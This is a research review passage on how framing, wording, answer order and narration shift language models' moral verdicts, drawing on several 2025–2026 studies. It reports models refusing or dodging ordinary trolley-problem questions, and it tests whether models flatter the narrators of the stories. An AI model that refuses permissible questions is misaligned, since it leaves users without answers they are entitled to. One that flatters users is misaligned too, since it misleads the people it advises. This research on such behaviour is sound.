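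Their claim that no single number can replace the pair is a little too strong. All three of these judges have S + R = 1, so requiring the average of S and R to be above 0.5 would exclude them. But an average of 0.75 could come from a judge who misses half the relevant changes or from one who reacts to half the irrelevant ones, and those faults call for different remedies.

In one experiment, seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With S held to at least 0.90, the models averaged 0.945 on S but only 0.319 on R, so they missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered.

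R counts any change in the answer as a success, right or wrong, as does the "change alignment" score that Chen and colleagues use in their tests of Chinese criminal law. A model that picks one of ten possible sentences at random will change its answer 90% of the time and score 0.9. A model also scores if it lengthens a sentence after the tester adds self-defense to the facts. Chen and colleagues check separately whether the model cites the correct statutes, but that requires an answer key. Without one, a tester can subtract the share of changes in the wrong direction from the share in the right direction, so that random answers score zero on average.

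### Refusals, ties and coding errors

Models sometimes refuse to judge, or they return an answer the software can't read. Suppose a model gives usable verdicts on both versions of 90 cases out of 100, and the verdict flips in 9 of them. Leaving out the other ten cases gives a flip rate of 10%. The true rate could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the ten would have flipped, to 19%, if all would have. Huang and Zhang leave out invalid replies but check their main results for the constrained answer formats against such worst-case bounds.

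The edit can also cause a refusal. If a model judges a man's theft but declines to judge the same theft by a woman, excluding the pair hides the difference. It is safer to report the refusal rate for each version or to count refusal as a separate verdict.

Tests also need a rule for ties. The Reddit researchers dropped 40 posts on which three runs had given three different verdicts. These few posts were among the least stable cases, so dropping them slightly lowers the flip rate. For rankings, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lets models place candidates equal. A model forced to rank identical applications would produce an arbitrary order, and the main pattern in it would be a preference for certain positions on the list.

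When a model answers in prose, researchers often use a second model to label the verdict. If the labeling model mislabels 10% of yes-or-no verdicts at random, two identical verdicts will appear to differ 18% of the time. If the same labeling model is used on the repeated runs, the noise floor will account for these errors, provided they are equally common on both versions.

Evidence on using models to code answers is mixed. Huang had models state their decisions in prose and used models from two families to code the answers. The coders could also record that an answer made no clear commitment. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and never assigned opposite decisions.

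Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, had less success. Two people sorted 198 answers into five classes, and GPT-4o-mini matched the final human labels 81% of the time. But it never used the classes for uncertainty and refusal, where 23 of the answers belonged. The newer GPT-5-mini sorted all the answers into two classes.

Verdicts can be classified more reliably when the classes are coarser. In a human check of 100 free-text answers in the Reddit study, agreement was 66% on the five verdicts (κ = 0.57) and 89% on whether the narrator was to blame (κ = 0.76). But with the coarser classes, a change from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault" no longer counts as a flip.

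### Comparing free text directly

Another approach compares the texts without coding them. An early example is semantic graph entropy, which Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, tested on 11 models that are now old. They had a model write five paraphrases of each moral question, collected answers to all five, and had a model condense each answer into a "rule of thumb", meaning the moral principle behind it. Software calculated the similarity sᵢⱼ between each pair of rules. Then

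pᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ  and  H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The consistency score is H scaled by the average similarity, then converted so that higher scores mean more consistency. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, at 0.681, and GPT-4 scored 0.641. On 500 questions, the score correlated at 0.56 with people's judgments of whether the answers meant the same thing, or at 0.59 when the score was calculated from the rules. A standard measure of text similarity reached about 0.52.

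The entropy H contributes little to the score. If all five rules are equally similar to one another, every pᵢ is 1/5 and H is at its maximum, however high or low that similarity is. Even with four identical rules and one unrelated one, H is 95% of its maximum. The score therefore depends mostly on the average similarity, but similar texts can express opposite verdicts, such as "You may lie to protect a friend" and "You may not lie to protect a friend". A model that always gives the same bland answer will also score well. Kilov and colleagues point out this weakness in invariance measures generally.

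*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that accounts better for noise. The test samples many answers to each version and checks whether the two sets differ by more than the model's ordinary variation. It produces an effect size and a p-value, but neither shows whether the verdict changed or only the style.

### Indices for negation and syntax

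Some indices measure whether a model's stance stays the same when the grammar of a proposal changes. One is the Syntactic Variation Index, from *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026). Elkins and Chun word each proposal in four ways: "should do X", "should not do X", "should achieve the goal even if it means X", and "should not achieve the goal if it means X". They count agreement with the positive forms and disagreement with the negative forms as endorsing X. The index is the highest endorsement rate minus the lowest. They call a model robust on a dilemma if the index is below 0.2.

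Noise can only raise a highest-minus-lowest score. With the 30 runs per wording that Elkins and Chun used, a model that endorsed X exactly half the time under every wording would score about 0.19 on average. In *Framing Instability*, Elkins and Chun use the same formula under the name Negation Sensitivity Index, but they simulate the score a model would get if wording had no effect and subtract it. This lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.18 to 0.07.

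The scoring rule also overstates endorsement. Someone who disagrees that a man "should not rob the store" may not think he should rob it. People read 102 answers that the rule had counted as endorsements and found that 39 were not. In 25 of those 39, the reasoning opposed the act. The last two wordings also change more than the negation, since they add a goal and a condition.

A simpler check uses only the first two wordings. If a is the rate of agreement with "should do X" and b is the rate of agreement with "should not do X", then a + b − 1 is negative for a model that tends to reject both and positive for one that tends to accept both. The four small open-weight models in *Framing Instability* averaged −0.54. Someone who thinks X is permissible but not required could coherently reject both, but only one of 198 human-coded answers expressed that view. The check does not detect random answering,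 because a model that agrees with each statement half the time scores zero, the same as a consistent model.

### Effects too small to detect

A test that finds no change may have been too small to detect one. If 21 runs all give the same verdict, the chance of a different verdict on the next run could still be as high as 13%, since at that rate 21 runs would all agree about 5% of the time (0.87²¹). Elkins and Chun estimate that their 30 runs per wording give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 30 points. Huang and Zhang therefore call an effect "unresolved" rather than absent when its margin of error includes zero.

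To show that an effect is negligible, a tester has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Vohra and Ravikiran did this in an audit of racial bias, after checking that their method could detect differences they had planted. They took their limit, 0.067 places in a ranking of four candidates, from the largest gap in an earlier study. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

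For hiring, they collected extra data and estimated the difference between Black and White candidates at 0.008 places, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to 0.060, which ruled out a penalty as large as the limit. They could detect only differences of at least 0.132 places for lending and 0.232 for medical triage, so they could have missed a penalty of the size found in the earlier study.

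## Moral verdicts and the way the question is asked

A tester can change only the question about a dilemma, by replacing "Do you approve?" with "Do you oppose?", reordering "yes or no" as "no or yes", or relabeling the options. These edits add no facts, so a model with a settled view should give the same verdict each time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models do not hold up, because the presentation of the options had biased the answers.

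### A bias toward "no"

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models that are now old: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) describes the four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, the models and 285 Americans judged 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought. The second had 474 new participants and used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. The third used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

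The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Suppose someone hates their job, but the job helps many people. Staying is the altruistic choice, and it requires no action. In problems of this kind, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

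The other bias was a tendency to answer "no". Someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" should get opposite answers, but a model with this bias tends to say "no" to both. 404 Media reports that the average yes–no difference on the Reddit cases was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

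In the fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had further training as a chatbot, and one had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed both biases strongly. This suggests companies introduce the biases when they train a model to behave well in conversation, though the evidence comes from one model family.

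Some philosophers would defend a preference for omission, but answering "no" to two opposite questions is hard to defend. The experiments don't show why the models answered this way. A model might favor the word "no", favor the option printed last, or tend to reject whatever it is asked about.

### Separating order, word and verdict

Huang separates these explanations by varying each of them independently. The model reads a dilemma and answers either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a course of action, with everything else in the question identical. Each question appears both with "yes" printed before "no" and with "no" printed before "yes". This makes four versions. Suppose a model gives these answers:

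| Question | Printed first | Share answering "yes" | Share favoring the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Do you approve? | no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Do you oppose? | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Do you oppose? | no | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Approval averages 0.55, so the model leans slightly toward the action. The order effect is 0.20, the amount by which printing "yes" first raises the share of "yes" answers to each question. The share of "yes" answers also averages 0.55. A model with no preference for "yes" would average 0.50 whatever its stance, because every "yes" to one question should go with a "no" to the other. The excess of "yes" answers is therefore 0.05.

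A tester who always prints "yes" first sees only two of the four rows. The model favors the action 70% of the time under one question and 40% under the other, so the tester finds a gap of 0.30 and may conclude that the model has a strong preference for "yes". A tester who always prints "no" first gets 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, and may conclude that the same model has a slight preference for "no". If d₁ is the gap with "yes" first and d₂ the gap with "no" first, then

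order effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2 = (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20

word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2 = (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.10.

Order accounts for two-thirds of the 0.30 gap, and the word effect accounts for the rest. The word effect is twice the 0.05 excess because each extra "yes" raises approval under one question and lowers it under the other.

The term "word effect" is a little misleading. The only way to affirm something in a yes-or-no question is to say "yes", so an excess of "yes" could come from a preference for the word or from a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. Huang calls the second tendency "verdict attachment". To tell the two apart, Huang adds a third factor, the label. The model has to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and the letters swap meanings in half the versions. Two questions, two orders and two labelings make eight versions. If the model in the example only favors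 the word "yes", it will choose the letter that means yes half the time, but if it tends to affirm, it will choose that letter 55% of the time, whether it is "A" or "B".

All of this treats "approve" and "oppose" as exact opposites, but someone who is neutral about an action could honestly say "no" to both. Huang replies that 97.5% of the models' free-form answers committed to one course of action. The tendency to answer "no" also fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced the words "yes" and "no", which is hard to explain if the models were expressing neutrality.

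### What the crossed design found

Huang gave this test to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the summer of 2026, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Huang took the 20 dilemmas almost word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. The main results cover 18 of them, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. Every combination showed at least one bias at the usual 95% level, and 20 of the 23 still did after Huang corrected for the number of comparisons and set aside effects of 0.05 or less.

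Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest gap, −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. With "yes" printed first, it said "yes" to fewer than 5% of the approve and oppose questions combined. Its preference for the word "no" accounts for −0.70 of the gap, and its preference for the option printed last accounts for −0.21, so the gap was smaller, −0.49, when "no" was printed first. Its verdict attachment was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar pattern, with a gap of −0.74 that came almost equally from word and order. These figures are rough because some of both models' answers were unreadable. For Sonnet 4.5, only 43% of the planned sets of four matching answers were complete.

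OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had a gap of only −0.08 and a word effect of −0.03, so it would pass an ordinary test with flipped questions. But when it answered with letters, its verdict attachment was 0.42, the highest of all, meaning it chose the affirmative letter about 71% of the time. A model without the bias would do so half the time. The result held for five pairs of labels and three levels of reasoning, with values from 0.16 to 0.42. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, with verdict attachments of 0.26 and 0.32 despite gaps of only 0.07 and 0.12.

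Luna's two results seem to conflict, because a model that tends to affirm should also say "yes" too often when it answers in ordinary words. A bias against the word "yes" may cancel out the tendency, or the tendency may appear only when the model has to translate its verdict into a label.

Another of Huang's experiments suggests that the wording of the question also matters. Huang asked about two opposite actions, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with margins of error that included zero. The figure of 0.42 is therefore better evidence of how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose" than of a general habit of affirming.

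No standard correction for option order would work for all these models. In the yes-or-no questions, both Google models favored the option printed first, while the Claude models with a sizable order effect favored the one printed last. When the options had other labels, even the same model sometimes favored the opposite position.

### Finding the stance behind the answers

The models had fairly stable views of the dilemmas. Huang measured these views by asking the models to rate how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, rather than asking yes-or-no questions. The ratings used 24 combinations of scale, direction, wording and course of action. A model's stance on a dilemma is its average rating of one course minus its average rating of the other, and can range from −1 to 1. Switching between equivalent ways of asking for ratings typically changed the stance by 0.10 to 0.21, far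 less than the largest yes-or-no gap. The models' free-text answers agreed well with the stance from ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas, and equally well with the average of the balanced yes-or-no questions. A tester who has to use yes-or-no questions can therefore recover the stance by averaging over all the versions.

A model can look robust just because it finds the dilemmas easy. To check for this, Huang models the chance of a verdict as

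p = σ((θ ± m) / s),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the stance, m is how far the form of the question pushes the model, and s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as its stance changes. The sign before m depends on which way the question pushes. If θ is far from zero, the push makes almost no difference.

Gemini 3 Flash is less robust than its near-zero gap suggests. It was near a tie on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curve suggests two opposing biases, one toward the word "no" and one toward the first option. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning is a better example of robustness. It was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a word effect could easily have appeared, but the estimate of m was −0.03, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.09. However, its verdict attachment was 0.22 when it answered with letters.

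### Proposals with and without "not"

In their negation audits, Elkins and Chun present a model with a proposal and ask whether it agrees. Their paper *Syntactic Framing Fragility* covers 39,975 decisions by 23 models on 14 dilemmas from seven fields, such as medicine, finance and war. The average Syntactic Variation Index was 0.52, meaning that a model's rate of endorsing an action differed on average by 52 percentage points between the most and least favorable wordings. The index averaged 0.81 for small open-weight models, compared with 0.36 for American commercial models and the same for Chinese ones.

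*Framing Instability* covers 16 models and about 27,000 decisions. It uses the same seven fields and many of the same models, so it is not an independent confirmation. These are the endorsement rates that Elkins and Chun found for each wording:

| Proposal | Chinese commercial | US commercial | Small open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do X | 37% | 25% | 24% |
| Should not do X | 21% | 34% | 77% |
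| Should achieve the goal even if it means X | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| Should not achieve the goal if it means X | 44% | 57% | 100% |

The small models rejected about three-quarters of the proposals of either kind, disagreeing with "should not do X" 77% of the time and with "should do X" 76% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 similarly said "no" to both of Huang's questions. The 77% looks as if small models recommend an action when someone says not to do it because the scoring rule counts disagreement with "should not do X" as endorsement of X.

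Elkins and Chun think the most likely explanation is that models react to words like "rob" and overlook the "not". A model that reads "should not rob" as "should rob" would reject both statements. A model that favors the answer "disagree" would also reject both, and neither audit ruled this out by varying the order or labels of the answers.

One of their examples also fits the explanation badly. A soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models endorsed firing 100% of the time, whether the prompt said "should fire" or "should not fire", and Elkins and Chun say the models ignored the negation. But under the scoring rule, this result means the models agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that he should not, which is consistent. A model that overlooked the "not" would have agreed with both statements.

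Commercial models could be inconsistent too. In another dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The American models agreed 40% of the time with the statement that he should rob it, but disagreed 98% of the time with the statement that he should not.

The overall swings look much smaller in estimates based on human coding of 198 answers. In these estimates, models of all kinds genuinely supported the action 34% of the time under "should do X", 26% under "should not do X" and 42% under the last wording in the table.

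Randomness is an unlikely cause of the remaining instability. When Elkins and Chun reran some models at temperature 0, the average index rose from 0.67 to 0.80. Chance could easily have produced that rise, but the index should have fallen sharply if randomness had been the main cause.

### Refusals in the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they do, usually favor saving the five in both cases, while most people are much more reluctant to push the person than to pull the lever.

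Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported a "utilitarian turn" in 2025: o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, gave more utilitarian answers to both problems than GPT-4o, which doesn't. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) disputes the finding. Himmelreich repeated the original questions 1,000 times on each of four OpenAI models, then tried four versions of each question 100 times per model. The original question only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" One new version described the situation in full, and another asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The table gives the share of "yes" answers; o3-mini and o3 are the reasoning models.

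| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: "permissible" | Footbridge: original | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o said "yes" to the original trolley question only 14% of the time, mostly because it refused or gave no clear verdict in 69% of its answers. When the question described the situation, it always said "yes". GPT-4o-mini, another non-reasoning model, always said "yes" even to the original question. So on the trolley problem, the apparent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models came from GPT-4o's answers to the original wording.

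Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's refusals to the request for advice, "Should I…?" But the refusals disappeared in the version that described the situation, which also asked "Should I pull the lever?", so the request can't be the whole explanation. Asking whether an act is permissible also changes the meaning of the question, since someone can consistently hold that pushing the person is permissible but that nobody ought to do it. GPT-4o-mini's jump from 0% to 92% on the footbridge could reflect that view, but there is reason to doubt it because the model answered "yes" even to a version of the trolley problem that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

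The original finding partly holds in the footbridge case. When the situation was described, o3-mini chose to push 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the non-reasoning models never did. This difference did not show up with the original question because o3-mini refused to answer it 86% of the time and o3 55%.

Some studies would have left those refusals out of their results. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for example, gave two models the exact questions that people had answered, and when a model declined, asked it again to pick one of the options. Asking again produces a verdict to compare with the human ones, but that verdict may depend on the extra pressure to answer.

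GPT-4o's answers also changed over time. On March 5, 2026, 30% of its answers to the original trolley question were "yes". Nine days later, the same version of the model answered "yes" 14% of the time. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, but couldn't confirm it. A tester who tries one wording this week and another the next could mistake such a change for a framing effect. Himmelreich collected the data for his four versions on a single day, which makes this mistake less likely in his comparison.

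### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning often makes verdicts less dependent on the form of the question. In *Framing Instability*, Elkins and Chun found an index of 0.20 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and 0.47 for the non-reasoning version. The two versions may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Huang compared settings of the same model and found that reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's gap from −0.91 to about −0.21. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of every kind at its maximum reasoning setting.

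But reasoning can remove one bias and leave another. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the order effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the word's effect. GPT-5.4 mini's gap grew from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 with a little, then fell to 0.11 with more. As Luna's reasoning increased, its gap barely changed but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, so a tester who measured only the gap would have missed the improvement. In Himmelreich's results, the reasoning models were steadier than GPT-4o on the trolley problem, but on the footbridge problem o3-mini ranged from 2% to 71% while GPT-4o stayed at 0%.

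Turning reasoning on also doesn't guarantee that a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of Huang's questions. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven tokens. A test that compares answers with reasoning on and off may therefore be comparing two sets of nearly immediate answers, which the tester can detect by checking how many tokens the model used.

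The reasoning also has to come before the verdict, because an explanation that follows the verdict can't influence it. *Framing Instability* required models to give their decision before their explanation. Human coders found that the explanation contradicted the decision in 13% of the answers they checked, and in 32% of those from the small open-weight models.

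## Moral verdicts and the way the situation is described

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how much a model's verdict on a quarrel changes with the way the story is told, for example in the first or third person, with an excuse or an apology, or with or without a remark about the weather. They edited 2,939 Reddit posts from January to March 2025 and collected 129,156 verdicts on the edited versions from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Newer models have since replaced all four.

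| Edit | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a sentence | The narrator's height, age and weight disappear from a post about body image | 7.9% |
| Change a trivial detail | A talk about an inheritance now happens over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Add a trivial detail | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| First person, without forum slang | "AITA for…" becomes "Am I at fault for…" | 21.3% |
| Third person | "I dated my ex" becomes "The main person dated their partner" | 27.3% |
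| Narrator expresses guilt | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Others blame the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Narrator admits a habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Narrator claims innocence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Others support the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
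| Other party has a habit | "This is just how she always acts" | 10.6% |

Much of the 7.5% overall flip rate for the edits to minor details is probably noise, since the models' noise floors ranged from 4% to 13%. Some of the edits may also have changed relevant details. At least three of the four models changed their verdict when an edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from the post about body image, where those facts could well matter.

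The 24.3% for changes in point of view is well above any of these floors. On 37.9% of the posts, the verdict stayed the same after the minor edits but changed with the point of view.

### First-person and third-person accounts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative. But the first-person rewrites kept the same narrator and still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and the third-person rewrites flipped only 6 points more. Both kinds of rewrite removed the forum's slang and came with a different question and different answer labels, such as "At_Fault" instead of "You're the Asshole". These labels don't mean the same thing, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault but may not be an asshole. Much of the 24.3% may therefore come from the question and the labels.

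The third-person rewrites could also lose facts. In a dispute over a gaming chair, the rewrite changed "his old gaming chair" to "an old gaming chair", omitting who first owned it, which could matter. It also called the ex-boyfriend a "partner" without stating the partner's sex.

Even a perfect rewrite might justify a different verdict, because the narrator of the first-person version has a stake in the verdict and chose what to leave out. A skeptical adviser would therefore blame the narrator somewhat more in the first-person version, while a flattering adviser would blame the narrator less. A flip rate can't distinguish the two advisers because it counts changed verdicts without recording the direction of the change.

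Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested whether newer models favor the person telling the story. They gave each model Reddit posts on which the most popular comment had blamed the poster, both in the poster's own words and in a neutral third-person version. A model scores 1 on a post if it blames the poster more in the third-person version, 0 if it blames the poster less, and 0.5 if the verdict is the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, an older open-weight model, averaged 0.56, so telling the story themselves helped posters 12 percentage points more often than it hurt them.

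The newer models therefore don't flatter the narrator on average, at least on these posts. They could still be unstable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in this score. Their neutrality also depends on their instructions. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive to the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model instead wrote its answer first and then revised only the tone, the score was 0.48.

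A scenario's point of view can also determine whether the model is acting or watching. *ABHBench* (2026) tells a model that it is an android in a real situation, where shooting may be an option. Retelling the same scenarios in the third person significantly changed how often some models chose to shoot. A model's opinion about what an android should do is therefore weak evidence of what it would do in the android's place.

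### Self-justification and other people's opinions

The edits that add guilt, excuses or other people's opinions are harder to call irrelevant. If most of the narrator's friends think the narrator overreacted, that is some evidence that the narrator did, and a habit of overreacting is a new fact. Among the edits meant to increase blame, the friends' criticism had the largest effect, shifting verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points.

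Claims of innocence often backfired, raising the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, although caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally said no one was at fault. The edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models then blamed him, with Claude 3.7 calling him "paternalistic".

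The three edits meant to excuse the narrator changed 1,404 verdicts from excusing the narrator to blaming them, and only 938 in the other direction. When the models judged unedited posts again, the numbers were 15 and 20, so noise doesn't explain the pattern.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as a reason for suspicion. But the edits also often removed signs of doubt or regret. The man with the tea no longer asked whether he was wrong, and another narrator no longer wrote "I felt bad for blowing up". Regret is arguably relevant to blame, so the models could have judged narrators more harshly because it was missing. Adding the claim of innocence without deleting anything would separate the two explanations, although a narrator who expresses both regret and innocence may sound odd.

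### Why ambiguous cases flip most

Flips were most common where the original verdict was "no one is at fault" or "everyone is at fault". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give two flip rates for "no one", 30.2% and 54.0%, both far above the 8.9% for "the other party is at fault". Models are probably closest to a tie between verdicts on these "no one" and "everyone" posts, so a small change is enough to flip the verdict.

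The answer labels also contribute to the flips. "Everyone is at fault" is close in meaning to "the narrator is at fault" when the other party's share of the blame is small, so a slight change in how a model weighs the two people can change the label. Overall, 58% of flips reversed whether the narrator was blamed or excused, while 42% changed the label but not that status. Reversals made up only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips, compared with 78% of Qwen's.

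### Changing the instructions but not the story

In the main experiment, a model gave its verdict first and then explained it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried three other ways of asking on a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. They asked for the explanation first, moved the instructions to the system message (text the model reads before the user's message), or gave the model only the post and let it answer freely.

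On the unedited posts in this sample, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%. The share changed by moving them ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 to 39% for GPT-4.1, the model with the lowest noise floor. The new system message also had shorter definitions of the verdicts, so the location of the instructions may not be the only cause.

Across the whole sample, the structured protocols agreed with one another in 67.6% of cases (κ = 0.55). In a wider comparison, which appears to have included the free-text protocol, only 35.7% of model–post pairs had the same verdict under all three protocols. The three structured protocols alone gave the same verdict in 59% to 68% of cases, depending on the model.

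Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol affects verdicts more than anything else they varied, but the sample they used to test it exaggerates the difference. They used GPT-4.1's answers to select equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. The sample therefore had a much larger share of fragile cases than the set they used to measure the effects of retelling.

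Free-text answers differed from the standard verdicts 55% of the time. Some of this difference comes from using GPT-4.1-mini to convert the text into verdicts, since it matched two human coders on only 48% and 56% of 59 answers. It was much better at recognizing whether an answer blamed the narrator at all. By that measure, 775 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to excusing them when the models answered in free text, and only 100 went the other way. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely supply a list of possible verdicts, so they may receive gentler judgments than these models give in structured tests.

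### What the reasoning traces contained

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning before answering made verdicts only slightly more consistent when they compared closely related models. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 69.2% of cases with reasoning and 67.8% without. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% for the reasoning model R1 and 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4%, compared with 58.9% for GPT-4.1, but those models differ in more than reasoning.

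They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify more than 9,800 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer. In 58% of the traces, the model had taken a side within the first third of its analysis. Only 28% contained a serious check of the conclusion, such as making the best case for the person the model later blamed. Such checks appeared in 50% of Claude's traces and 14% of those from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

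Models were less consistent when they checked their conclusions. When a model's traces contained some kind of check under all three protocols, its verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when none of them did. The models tended to check the same posts, so difficult posts probably caused both the checking and the disagreement, and the gap is not evidence that checking makes verdicts unstable.

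### Unrelated stories before a dilemma

Shaw and colleagues also tried their emotional stories with Reddit quarrels. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, blamed everyone involved 7.1 points more often after an unpleasant story than after no story, and about 4.5 points more often than after a neutral story. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change on these posts. The unrelated story's point of view may also matter. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that first-person stories of wrongdoing shifted later moral decisions more than equivalent third-person stories.

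### Adding benefits, suffering and family ties

Sauter and Schirmer studied additions that many people would consider relevant. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill". They wrote 585 variations that each mention a benefit of breaking the rule, describe suffering vividly, or make the person affected a relative or friend. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, ten times for each combination of three question formats and two orders of the options. The effect of an addition is the share of rule-breaking answers when it is included minus the share when it is left out.

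Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the benefits had the largest effect. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic changed less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Claude Sonnet 5 has since replaced, was among the models that responded most to suffering and close relationships.

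Sauter and Schirmer didn't test irrelevant additions as a control, so it's unclear how much an irrelevant sentence would have changed the answers. But the answers shifted in a consistent direction, which suggests that the models responded to the content of the additions.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size but in a different order: 12.2 points for close relationships, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for benefits. Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the dilemmas that moved people most also moved the models most. For six models, one from each provider, they report 18 correlations, ranging from −0.12 to 0.61. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be clearly different from zero, and only three did. The survey is too small to show how closely any of these models follows human reactions.

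Sauter and Schirmer then changed how strongly Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, responded to the additions. As a network reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Let h(x) be the activations for the original dilemma and h(v(x)) those for the version with an addition. The average difference gives a direction

s = Σ wᵢ [h(v(xᵢ)) − h(xᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the amount by which the addition made the model more likely to break the rule in dilemma i. While the model reads a new dilemma, software replaces h with h + αs and rescales the result to its original length. A positive α should strengthen the response to the addition, and a negative α should weaken it.

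The method worked on 32 dilemmas not used to calculate s. At α = 5 the shifts grew, and at α = −5 they disappeared or reversed. A reversed shift is a new inconsistency, because the model becomes less likely to choose to break a rule when, for example, its family is in danger. The method also lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 points.

### Reducing framing effects with a model's own values

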